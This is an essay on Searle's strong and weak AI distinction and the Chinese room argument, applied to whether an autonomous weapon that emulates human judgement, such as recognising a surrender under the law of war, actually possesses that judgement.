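# Strong AI, weak AI and military judgement: whether a machine that emulates human capacities has them

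## What "strong AI" and "weak AI" mean

The American philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" in 1980 to name two claims about computers and minds. Strong AI is the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind, and weak AI is the claim that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind. Both terms have since acquired other meanings. People now use them in arguments about weapons, where a common view is that a machine can only imitate the understanding, judgement or sympathy that a decision to kill requires.

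Whether to fire on a person who may be surrendering can be hard to judge. *Ucrania cambia las normas de la guerra* (El Español, 2026) reports that in January 2026 three Russian soldiers walked towards a Ukrainian combat robot with their arms raised and lay down on the ground, following instructions from the people steering it from a safe distance. In earlier fighting, soldiers who pretended to surrender had set off grenades when Ukrainian troops came close. Human operators decided what to do about the three men. Human operators also controlled the attack described in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026), in which aerial drones and armed ground vehicles killed a squad of five near Dobropillya.

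If no operator were watching, the machine would have to pick out a human figure, perhaps in smoke or bad light, and distinguish arms raised in surrender from an arm raised to throw. It would also have to allow for a faked surrender without assuming that every surrender is fake. Sensors and software might manage all of that. Some people think the machine would need something more, such as an understanding of what the man is trying to communicate, or some concern for whether he lives. Searle's terms bear on whether a computer could have either, and whether it would matter if it did not.

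### Searle's two claims

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, described strong AI as the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", in the sense that computers with the right programs "can be literally said to understand and have other cognitive states". Strong AI also included a second claim, which later writers mostly drop, that if the programmed computer has cognitive states, its program explains how people think. According to weak AI, which Searle also called "cautious" AI, computers matter to psychology mainly as "a very powerful tool" for stating hypotheses more precisely and testing them more strictly. Searle had no objection to weak AI and argued only against strong AI.

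His main example was the work of Roger Schank, a researcher at Yale whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer no, although the story never mentions it, and Schank's programs could give answers of this sort. A supporter of weak AI could use such a program to test a theory about how readers fill the gaps in a story. A supporter of strong AI would add that the machine understood the story. One person could hold both views of the same program.

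Strong and weak AI are two claims, not two kinds of machine, so strictly speaking a missile cannot be "weak AI". A writer who calls it that usually means that strong AI is false of the missile, and that running its program does not give it a mind.

Strong AI is also a claim specifically about programs. Searle counted the brain as a machine, so he thought that some machines can think, and he allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He denied only that running a program could ever be enough by itself for thinking. His argument was the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also notes that Searle did not set out to show that no machine can think.

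He thought a program lacks *intentionality*, which is the philosophical term for mental states being about something. The term has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. Thoughts about Harry Potter have intentionality even though he doesn't exist, but a vague anxiety with no object does not.

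Searle explained the lack with two terms from linguistics. *Syntax* is the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them, and *semantics* is what the symbols mean. If a user types "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, it will print "4". On Searle's account, the computer has only rules that lead from some marks to another mark, and the user takes the last mark to stand for a number. The same would be true of a weapon whose software labelled a camera image "surrendering". The label is there for the engineers, and the program would run just as well if the label were "17".

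Everyday speech obscures this distinction, as Searle pointed out. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open and that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature, but they don't conclude that the door has beliefs. Similarly, saying that a weapon "selects" a target or "decides" to fire is not evidence that it literally does so, though those verbs may be literally true of some machine one day.

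### How the terms changed

In a later paper, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle defined strong AI as the view that "all there is to having a mind is having a program", and weak AI as the view that computers can simulate brain processes and mental processes. In a 1990 *Scientific American* passage quoted in MIT course notes, he compared computer models of the mind to models of the weather or the economy. The change from "useful tool" to "can simulate" is small, but it turned weak AI from a claim about how to do psychology into a claim about what computers can do.

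In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their widely used textbook, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define the weak AI hypothesis as the claim that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the strong AI hypothesis as the claim that machines that do so are actually thinking. They remark that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and do not care about the strong one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* makes nearly the same distinction, but adds that strong AI requires only *some* artificial computation to be thought, so a fairly modest program could prove it true.

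Weak AI need not be narrow. *Conscious AI* (2021) cites the philosophers Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, who define weak AI as machines that appear to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and strong AI as machines that really have them, including consciousness. A weak AI in this sense might pass for a person in every conversation.

In popular use, "weak AI" instead means narrow AI, a system competent in one limited domain, and "strong AI" means general AI, a system competent across most domains. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017) uses "Strong AI" and "Artificial General Intelligence" interchangeably and applies "weak AI" to existing systems that solve specific problems. A course from The Open University shows how the senses could have merged. It defines weak AI by intelligent behaviour, much as Russell and Norvig do, and then adds that such systems are "likely to be quite narrow",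 so students learn a limit of the technology of the day as part of the term's meaning.

The label "strong AI" now covers ideas that have little to do with one another. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of strong AI and related terms. One requires a strong AI to be conscious. Another defines it as a computer system that no human operator controls or influences in any way, which would make a fully autonomous weapon strong AI almost by definition. The paper also includes Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition of artificial general intelligence, which requires systems that are usable in almost any phase of "industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be necessary. A system could meet this test of usefulness without having any beliefs. Some technical writers do distinguish these ideas. The survey *Large language models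 for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) calls general AI "fundamentally different from Strong AI", because general AI is a matter of broad ability and strong AI is a matter of real mental states.

The table separates how broad a machine's abilities are from whether it has a mind. "Searle's line" is his distinction between having a mind and merely simulating one. The table extends that distinction to label machines, as most later writers do.

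| | Narrow: competent in one limited domain | General: competent across most domains |
|---|---|---|
| **Without a mind** | A desk adding machine. *Searle's line: weak. Popular sense: weak.* | A system that handles nearly any task a person can, with no mental states. *Searle's line: weak. Popular sense: strong.* |
| **With a mind** | A robot with the consciousness and desires of a dog, and no language. *Searle's line: strong, if its program is what gives it a mind. Popular sense: weak.* | A machine that thinks, and does so across the human range. *Searle's line: strong, on the same condition. Popular sense: strong.* |

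The adding machine is Searle's example, and the doglike robot comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The table does not assume that every box will one day be filled. The top right and bottom left boxes matter because the two usages give opposite answers there. As long as all computers were narrow and few people took them to have minds, both usages classed them as "weak" and the difference did no harm. Large language models, which write essays and pass professional examinations, are hard to classify as narrow, but their breadth does not settle whether they have minds.

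### The weapons and the rules

The United States Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat this as the standard view and report that a United Nations expert group has agreed on a similar definition for lethal systems. The robot that took the three prisoners was not autonomous by this standard, because people were steering it.

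The definition does not mention intelligence or a mind. It covers missile interceptors and even landmines, and Lundgren and Wood complain that, read literally, it also covers combat dogs and human soldiers. Some governments have used stricter definitions. Until recently the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which meant that a weapon without understanding could not be autonomous. Lundgren and Wood object to definitions that prejudge the debates they are meant to serve, and the objection is a good one here, because the British definition settles in advance whether autonomous weapons can lack understanding.

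The law of war limits what any weapon may do, whether a person or a machine aims it. Under the rule of *distinction*, a force may attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The three men in front of the robot were soldiers, so neither rule would have protected them. Their protection came from being *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts combatants as out of the fight if they are in the enemy's power, cannot defend themselves because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, or clearly express an intention to surrender. Nobody may attack them as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. According to DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, the surrender clause comes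 from Article 41 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to kill a combatant who has surrendered.

Soldiers can express the intention to surrender by raising their hands, discarding their weapons or showing a white flag, or, in the words of the ICRC's glossary, in "any other suitable fashion". The list of signs is open-ended, and each sign indicates something in the soldier's mind. The law also forbids pretending to surrender, which is perfidy. In an easy case, a machine that reacted only to the sign and a person who understood the intention behind it would both hold their fire.

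### The argument and its two readings

A machine *emulates* a capacity when it produces the outward results that a being with the capacity would produce. It *possesses* the capacity when it has the capacity itself, including any inner state or process that is part of it.

1. Some decisions in war require a capacity C.
2. Weapon systems are weak AI.
3. Weak AI at most emulates C.
4. Emulating C is not possessing C.
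5. So such systems cannot properly make those decisions.

C might be an understanding of gestures, a sense of what the situation calls for, sympathy, or a moral motive. The choice matters because premise 3 cannot hold for every capacity. Searle granted that his adding machine has "calculating capacities" although it has no intentionality, so if C were arithmetic, the machine would have it.

"Require" in premise 1 can mean two things. The first is that whoever lacks C will decide worse, so the machine will shoot people whom a competent soldier would have spared, or be deceived by the man with the grenade. This is a claim about performance, and premise 4 adds nothing to it. A complete emulation would produce the same results as having C, so the objection holds only if the emulation falls short. Whether it does has to be tested, and the answer may vary by weapon and by year.

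Intuition is a poor substitute for testing what a machine can do. Russell and Norvig cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed 20 studies of expert predictions, such as which students would do well in a training programme and which criminals would reoffend. In 19 of them, a simple statistical method beat the experts. Russell and Norvig conclude that a first guess about the mental processes a task requires is often wrong. Meehl's findings show that a task can seem obviously to require human judgement when it does not, but they do not show that a machine could read a gesture under fire, which is a very different task from those in the studies.

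The other reading concerns whether the machine possesses C. Imagine that, over a thousand encounters, a machine and a good soldier hold their fire for exactly the same people. Someone may still object that the machine had no idea what it was doing, and that a human life should not depend on such a thing. No test result can answer this objection, because the objector already accepts the results. The objector must instead defend premise 1 by explaining why C itself matters when its absence changes nothing that anyone can observe.

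Writers often leave it open which of the two they mean. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, holds that a machine could not lawfully be used unless it could "understand context" well enough to judge the appropriate use of force. This could mean that the machine must produce reliable results, or that it must really understand. The ambiguity lets critics switch between the two requirements in a debate. If a machine they said would perform badly does well in tests, they can object that it lacks real understanding. If they cannot say why real understanding matters, they can point to the prisoners a clumsy machine would kill. Both requirements may be right, but they need separate arguments.

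The argument can also go wrong over the term "weak AI". If it means narrow AI, premise 2 is true of many weapons, such as missile interceptors, which do one job. But premise 3 no longer follows, because a narrow system might still have the one capacity in question. A dog, for example, has a narrow range of abilities but does recognise its owner. Narrowness is a reason to expect mistakes outside the system's domain, which supports the claim about performance but doesn't show whether the system has the capacity.

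If "weak AI" instead has Russell and Norvig's meaning, the weapon can act as if it were intelligent. That does not rule out that it is intelligent, so the words "at most" in premise 3 have no support. They are justified only if "weak AI" means a system that has no mind, whatever it can do. Premise 3 is then close to true by definition for any C that consists in a mental state, but premise 2 becomes the claim that no weapon's program gives it a mind. The limits of today's weapons do not prove that claim, which needs something like Searle's case against strong AI. A writer who supports premise 2 with the narrowness of current systems and premise 3 with their lack of a mind has used "weak AI" for two different properties, and the conclusion does not follow.

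## Searle's argument that running a program is not understanding

Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment. He proposed testing any theory of the mind by imagining that one's own mind worked as the theory describes. According to strong AI, understanding consists of running the right program, so Searle imagined himself running Schank's program, which answers questions about stories set in restaurants.

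### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside then give him a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. Finally they give him a third batch and more English rules, which tell him what Chinese symbols to hand back in response. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone. A rule might tell him to take a certain squiggle from one basket and put it next to a different squiggle from another, an example that comes from a later version for general readers, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*

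Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the first batch a "script", Schank's term for stored information about what usually happens in a place such as a restaurant. They call the second batch a "story", the third "questions", the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". Searle supposes that the rules become so good, and he becomes so practised at following them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. When asked in Chinese whether the man ate the burnt hamburger, he hands back the Chinese for "no" without knowing that the story was about a hamburger or that anyone had asked him a question.

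In Searle's thought experiment, the people who give him the Chinese symbols also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers in the two languages look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English. Since he does everything with the Chinese symbols that a computer running the program would do, he concludes that the computer does not understand the stories either. When critics pointed out that understanding comes in degrees, Searle agreed, saying that he understood French less well than English and German less well than French, but he put the computer's understanding at zero.

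The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Searle's argument as follows. If strong AI is true, there is some program for Chinese that would make *any* system running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese, so strong AI is false. Because the claim covers every system that runs the program, one counterexample is enough to refute it, and that counterexample can be a person rather than a computer.

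### The argument in premises

Searle later restated the argument without the room:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves are neither the same thing as minds nor sufficient for them.

The Chinese room is meant to support premise 3. The man inside has all the syntax he could need, but he doesn't know what any of the symbols mean.

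However, Searle also said that premise 3 is true by definition "at one level", and that he took it for a logical truth. This makes the purpose of the room less clear. A symbol's shape is by definition different from its meaning, but it is not true by definition that a system which handles shapes in a sufficiently complicated way never comes to have thoughts with meaning. Strong AI denies only the second claim, so Searle needs the room to establish that one.

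The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar complaint in a companion article, *Could a Machine Think?* (1990). They wrote that premise 3 carries "90 percent of the weight" of a conclusion almost identical to it. Researchers in classical AI, who tried to build intelligence out of explicit rules for handling symbols, were betting that the right rules would produce the same mental states that people have. They may have been wrong, but Searle could not simply assume that they were.

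Other critics object to premise 1. A program printed on paper is purely formal and does nothing, but a computer running it is a physical object in which some voltages cause others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by arguing that following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake, because recipes are syntactic, cakes are crumbly, and syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.

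Searle's answer to this kind of objection was that strong AI itself treats the hardware as irrelevant, since it holds that the same program would produce a mind in silicon chips or in beer cans strung together with wire. Its supporters therefore cannot appeal to the physics of the machine when the program alone is not enough. This answer is fair against anyone who thinks silicon has special powers. But a supporter of strong AI can say that the pattern of causes matters even though the material does not, and that running a program is one way to give a machine that pattern. Premise 1 is true of programs, but it is less clear that it is true of machines running them.

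### The man and the system

The most common reply to the Chinese room is the *systems reply*, which holds that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rulebook, the baskets of symbols and his notes. He does the job of a computer's central processor, and nobody claimed that the processor understands stories by itself.

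Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and the symbols and do all the work in his head. The man could even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that the system would not understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him.

That last step does not follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by the philosopher Jack Copeland, who observes that parts of our brains solve difficult equations when we catch a cricket ball, although most of us could not solve those equations ourselves. A part of a person can therefore do something that the person can't, so perhaps a part of the man who has memorised the rulebook can understand Chinese even though he can't.

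According to the *virtual mind reply*, an extension of this idea, running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the whole system. Similarly, a games console creates characters with traits that the console lacks. It can run a clever character and a stupid one at the same time, although the console itself cannot be both. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether the man, or even the whole system, understands.

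The philosopher David Cole supports the reply by pointing out that a program that could pass for a native Chinese speaker would have to answer more than Searle's example questions about a hamburger. It would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be about Searle's height or breakfast, and his memories and opinions would not influence them. So if anyone understands the questions, it is not Searle, and his failure to understand them is no evidence that nobody does. Cole adds that one program might answer in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories in each language, and with the Chinese speaker denying any knowledge of Korean. That would look like two minds, and neither could be identical with the one man running the program.

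Searle thought that replies of this kind beg the question. The only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are good, and he meant the room to show that good answers are not enough. He also thought the same reasoning would give us far too many minds. One can describe the stomach as processing information, but nobody thinks it understands anything. The physicist Roger Penrose, who sides with Searle here, imagines the whole population of India carrying out the program. He finds it very implausible that this would bring about a disembodied understanding that none of the people were aware of.

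Cole's argument shows that the man's ignorance of Chinese is weaker evidence than Searle thought, though it does not prove that there is a second mind in the room. Searle needs *nothing* in the room to understand Chinese, and the man can only report on himself. For everything else in the room, we have to rely on what seems plausible, and people disagree about that.

Searle had a further argument that does not depend on the man's ignorance of Chinese. Suppose the man gets bored and treats the Chinese symbols as moves in a game of chess, while someone looking through the window takes them for predictions about the stock market. Searle asked which meaning the system has. Nothing about the symbols themselves makes one interpretation right and the others wrong. A natural response is that something outside the room might determine which is right.

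### The clerk in the weapon

The *robot reply* puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera and working arms and legs. The robot then handles the symbol for "hamburger" because there is a hamburger in front of it. On this view, the symbols get their meaning from such connections with the things they stand for.

Searle first pointed out that this reply gives up part of strong AI, because if understanding depends on connections with the outside world, it is not just a matter of running a program. He then imagined the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's limbs, but he does not know this. He does the same work and understands no more than before.

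Searle did not write about weapons here, but his robot example is easy to adapt. In a military version, a clerk sits in a sealed compartment inside an armed ground vehicle and receives rows of numbers on a paper tape. He follows a rulebook to combine each row with the rows before it and then press either a square button or a round one. The numbers come from the vehicle's cameras, the square button means "fire" and the round button means "hold", but he knows none of this.

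Three soldiers walk towards the vehicle with their arms raised. The clerk works through the numbers and presses the round button. A fourth man raises his arms and then reaches for a grenade, and the rules lead the clerk to press the square button. Suppose that the rulebook is so good, and the clerk so fast, that the vehicle always does what a careful soldier would have done. The clerk has still never decided to spare anyone, because he did not know that there was anyone to spare. On Searle's view the vehicle did not know either, because nothing in it grasps the situation any better than the clerk does.

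The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought Searle had drawn too strong a conclusion from his robot example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Fodor agreed that running a program is not enough for having beliefs, but held that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have them. He thought a man sitting in the robot's head and looking things up was the wrong sort of connection, but that this didn't rule out others.

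Fodor was relying on theories, often called *externalist*, on which an internal state gets its content from its connections to the outside world. Roughly, a creature has a concept of kiwis if it uses some internal state to represent the presence of kiwis and that state has the right causal link to them. The creature need not know that it has such a state. If a theory like this is correct, some state inside the vehicle could be about raised arms, even though the clerk has never heard of them. The theory would also explain why the numbers on his tape are not about chess.

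These theories do not make it easy for a machine to have beliefs. Fred Dretske, who helped to develop them, argued that a state has genuine content only if it has the right history of natural selection or learning. He thought most machines fail this test because their designers built the states in. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who thinks symbols need grounding in the senses, argues that even a robot with that grounding would lack the feeling of understanding.

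The encyclopedia also describes a case in which Searle's robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his rulebook without knowing what the robot is doing. He would not be guilty of the destruction, because he would not be the one who did it. Likewise, it would be strange to praise the clerk for sparing the three soldiers, or to blame him if the vehicle had shot them. This suggests that we should not look to the clerk to find out whether the vehicle understands what it is doing. It does not show that the vehicle understands, and there may be nobody in the vehicle who understands anything about the soldiers.

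Searle's first point, about what the robot reply gives up, is correct but of limited use to a critic of autonomous weapons. These weapons have cameras, motors and guns as well as programs. Someone could accept that no program alone is enough for understanding and still think that a program with the right connections to the world is enough, and an autonomous weapon would have at least some connections of that kind. A critic using the Chinese room against them therefore needs Searle's answer to the robot reply as well as the original argument.

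### Simulating a brain

The *brain simulator reply* replaces Schank's program, which stored facts about restaurants, with one that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If we deny that a machine running this program understands Chinese, it seems we must also deny that the speaker does.

Searle found this an odd thing for a supporter of strong AI to say, since its appeal was that we could understand the mind without studying the brain. He also thought the reply failed. He replaced the baskets of symbols with a system of water pipes, arranged like the connections in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man in the room follows the rulebook to open and close valves until the right answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of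 the neurons' firing but not their power to cause mental states, just as a simulation of a fire doesn't burn anything.

The water pipes are less convincing than the original room. In the room, Searle could judge from his own experience that he did not understand Chinese, but he cannot judge a huge network of pipes that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument now depends on the intuition that waterworks do not understand things, and many of Searle's critics think intuitions about such strange systems are worth little.

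Churchland and Churchland made this objection with a *luminous room*. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who objects that electricity and magnetism are forces, and that forces by themselves are not sufficient for light. To prove it, the critic waves a magnet up and down in a dark room, and the room stays dark. Maxwell was still right. The magnet produces waves of the same kind as light, but it moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, for us to see them. The critic has mistaken a fact about human eyes for a fact about light, and the Churchlands think Searle may similarly have mistaken a limit of his imagination for a fact about meaning.

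Searle replied that the cases differ. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physicists could discover that light is one of those effects. He argued that symbols have no physical effects of their own, so there is nothing left to discover about the zeros and ones of a program. This returns to the dispute over premise 1, because the computer that runs the program has many physical effects.

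The luminous room does not show that symbol manipulation produces understanding, and the Churchlands did not think it did. They agreed with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese. Like him, they expected classical AI to fail, but their reason was that its programs did badly at tasks that brains do quickly, such as recognising a predator against a confusing background. They had more hope for networks of simple units working in parallel, as neurons do.

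Searle thought the same argument applied to parallel networks. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of part of a network. None of them understands Chinese, so he concluded that the network does not either. Churchland and Churchland replied that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain can. They calculated that, because a brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with more than a thousand connections each, a fair simulation would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. They thought that if anyone did assemble such a gym, we should assume it could think until we had reason to believe otherwise.

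### Replacing a brain

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that a system's functional organisation, roughly the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, fully determines its conscious experience. His argument does not depend on judging a strange system from the outside. *Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red.

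Suppose that a silicon robot could have exactly the same organisation as your brain but no experience at all. Now imagine surgeons replacing your neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. Your behaviour stays the same throughout, because the organisation never changes. By the end you have the robot's brain, so your experience must have disappeared at some point.

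It would be strange if all your experience vanished when a single neuron was replaced. If it fades instead, then halfway through you have only dim experiences, yet you insist that the colours around you are as bright as ever. You would be thinking clearly but be badly wrong about your own experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible, so he concludes that your experience would not fade and the robot would have it too. In a second version, the surgeons install a silicon copy of part of your brain alongside the original, with a switch between them. If the copy produced different experiences, yours would change every time someone flipped the switch, without your ever noticing.

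The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the Chinese room with a thought experiment about a patient called Otto, in whom surgeons replace failing neurons with artificial ones. Searle, in his room, operates these by radio, following a rulebook and knowing nothing about Otto. As the disease progresses, Searle operates more and more of Otto's brain, but nobody else can tell the difference. If Searle is right about the room, Otto must at some point stop understanding what he says, but it is hard to say when, or whether he would notice.

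Someone who doubts that silicon can support experience may not be persuaded, because the artificial neurons would make Otto say that nothing had changed whether or not that was true. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* offers another way to resist Chalmers's argument. It assumes that the brain activity behind consciousness has a certain holistic structure, and Mogensen calls the need for that assumption the response's greatest weakness. Mogensen also points out that Chalmers's principle does not guarantee that a conscious silicon machine is possible, because the laws of nature might allow only living tissue to have the required organisation.

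Chalmers's argument applies only to machines that copy the organisation of a brain in fine detail, so it has little bearing on ordinary weapons. The clerk's vehicle does what a good soldier would do, but it may work in a completely different way. If it does, the argument gives us no reason to think it has any experience.

### Behaviour as evidence

The *combination reply* puts these ideas together. If a robot had a computer in its head that simulated a whole human brain, and nobody could tell the robot's behaviour from a person's, surely we would say that the robot had a mind.

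Searle agreed that we would believe the robot had a mind, and that this would be rational, "as long as we knew nothing more about it". If we then found out that a man inside was matching meaningless symbols according to rules, we would regard the robot as a clever dummy, because we would have another explanation of its behaviour. Searle contrasted this with dogs, which we believe have minds because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

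But being able to explain behaviour without mentioning understanding may not show that understanding is absent. If a neuroscientist one day explained everything a person says in terms of chemicals passing between neurons, we would not conclude that the person understood nothing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly objected that Searle's reasoning would show that brains do not understand either, since the chemicals mean nothing in themselves. Searle would answer that we already know that brains produce understanding. We do, but we know it from our own case, which does not tell us what else can produce it.

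According to the *other minds reply*, we know that other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves in the same way, we should say that it understands Chinese too. Searle answered that his question was what we attribute to other people when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them. He thought it must be more than carrying out certain computations, because a system could do that without a mind.

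Searle's argument is a good answer to the view that understanding is just behaving in the right way, but it is less useful for deciding what to believe about a particular machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of visiting aliens who speak our language but have a different biology. We would probably take them to understand us without first examining their brains, and Searle needs to explain why a robot should be different.

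The encyclopedia also raises a puzzle about evolution. Natural selection favours animals that behave in useful ways. If a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, selection could not favour the one that understands, and it is unclear why understanding evolved. This puzzle may have a solution that fits Searle's view. Selection can only work with the mechanisms that happen to arise, and perhaps the brains that first produced flexible behaviour did so by understanding things. If no animal had other mechanisms that could do the same job, it would not matter that such mechanisms were possible in principle.

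### What Searle does not claim

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls the debate over Searle's argument inconclusive. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows less about machines than people often suppose.

According to the *many mansions reply*, which Searle discussed, he has considered only today's computers, and engineers may one day build machines that have whatever it is about brains that produces understanding. Searle's only objection was that this changes the subject from programs to machines. Someone interested in machines rather than strong AI can reasonably take this as a concession, because it means that the Chinese room cannot rule out that a weapon will one day understand what it is doing.

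Searle also left open what a thinking machine might be made of. He thought that Martians might have minds even with brains made of different stuff, and that only investigation could show whether another chemistry could produce a mind. He argued that the machine would need at least the brain's power to produce a mind, much as an electric engine needs at least the power of a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. Churchland and Churchland replied that nobody knows which of the brain's powers matter. The engineer Carver Mead had already built an artificial retina out of electronic circuits, with output much like that of a real one, so at least the retina's function did not require the brain's chemicals.

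Searle did not claim to have proved that ordinary computers have no minds. His own computers gave off heat and made humming noises, and he said there was no logical reason why they could not give off consciousness too. He thought the idea scientifically out of the question, but he said that the Chinese room was not meant to refute it. If a computer were conscious in this way, its hardware would be responsible, not its program. So a critic who says that an autonomous weapon has no mind has to go beyond the Chinese room and claim that nothing else about the weapon gives it one. That is plausible for the weapons we have, but it is a claim about physics and biology, which a thought experiment about rulebooks does not establish.

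Searle assumed that the man in the room gives perfect answers, so his argument does not depend on how well a machine performs. In 1980 this was a generous assumption, since Schank's programs could answer only a few questions about simple stories. As late as 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment because he considered a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker "science fiction". Progress in AI has since weakened Damper's objection, but it does not affect Searle's argument, which already assumed such a program.

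Searle was impatient with people who say that computers will manage arithmetic but never love or humour. He agreed with AI researchers that such people change the standard whenever a computer meets it. He thought a computer could produce the right words about arithmetic, love or humour without understanding arithmetic or feeling love.

The Chinese room therefore gives us no reason to expect that a weapon will shoot the wrong people. The clerk's vehicle holds its fire whenever a careful soldier would, and Searle's argument still applies to it. How often the vehicle made mistakes would not be evidence for or against his argument. Someone who thinks that a weapon will make mistakes *because* it does not understand needs a different argument that a machine without understanding could not get the right results.

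Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, argued that people rely on a vast store of background knowledge that they never put into words, and on a sense of which parts matter at a given moment. He thought that programs made of explicit rules would keep failing because they lacked both. Progress in AI can show whether Dreyfus was right about what machines can do, but it cannot settle Searle's argument.

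## When emulating a capacity amounts to having it

Searle asked why anybody would expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything. He pointed out that a simulated fire will not burn down the neighbourhood, a simulated rainstorm will not drench anyone, and nobody expects to get milk by simulating lactation. He thought that people who expect a simulation to understand confuse simulation with duplication, and that the mistake is the same for storms, pain, love and thought.

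The usual reply is that a simulated calculation is a real calculation. Russell and Norvig make this point in *Philosophical Foundations* and add that a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, describes a program that writes music in the style of Bach. The music may be poor, but the computer has really written it. Likewise, if a computer simulates a gunner working out where a shell will land, the gun crew can use its answer.

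So premise 4 of the argument about weapons, that emulating a capacity is not the same as having it, is false for some capacities. Whether it is true for judgement or mercy depends on whether they are more like arithmetic, which a computer actually does when it simulates it, or more like a storm, which a computer can simulate without producing any rain.

### Storms, sums and diamonds

A storm consists partly of water, and a computer model of a storm contains none. Russell and Norvig point out that film crews also simulate storms, using sprinklers and wind machines, and that their actors get wet. A simulation can therefore have the effects of the real thing if it includes the right ingredients. Addition, by contrast, needs no particular ingredients, since adding 7 and 8 to make 15 can be done with beads, gears or circuits.

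Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, offers a more general test. He calls a property an *organisational invariant* if a system keeps it through any change that preserves the pattern of causes and effects among its parts. Flying is not one, because an aeroplane can have the same organisation on the ground as in the air. Digestion is not one either, because if surgeons gradually replaced a stomach with metal parts that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food. A computer can copy a system's causal pattern, so on Chalmers's view it can duplicate invariant properties but only simulate others, such as being a hurricane, which requires wind. Chalmers thinks that having a mind is an organisational invariant, partly because of his argument about replacing neurons with silicon chips.

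Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, replies that thinking is more like heating. A simulated furnace cannot heat a real house, and he thinks we are tempted to treat simulated thinking differently only because nobody but the thinker can observe thinking. Chalmers's test clarifies the disagreement but cannot settle it, because Chalmers and Harnad disagree about whether minds pass it.

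The philosopher John Haugeland compared artificial intelligence to two kinds of artificial diamond. A *simulated* diamond looks like a diamond but is made of something else, such as glass. A *synthetic* diamond is made in a laboratory, but as Rapaport says, it has the physical and chemical properties of a natural one, so it is a real diamond. Similarly, a machine's judgement might be real judgement even though it is artificial.

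Whether something is the real thing sometimes depends on its origin. Russell and Norvig borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chemically perfect copy of Château Latour, which would not be Château Latour because it would come from the wrong place. Capacities do not usually depend on origin in this way. Someone who taught herself to read maps has that ability as much as someone who learned at an officers' school. Origin matters somewhat more for beliefs on Dretske's theory, which holds that a mental state's content depends on its history.

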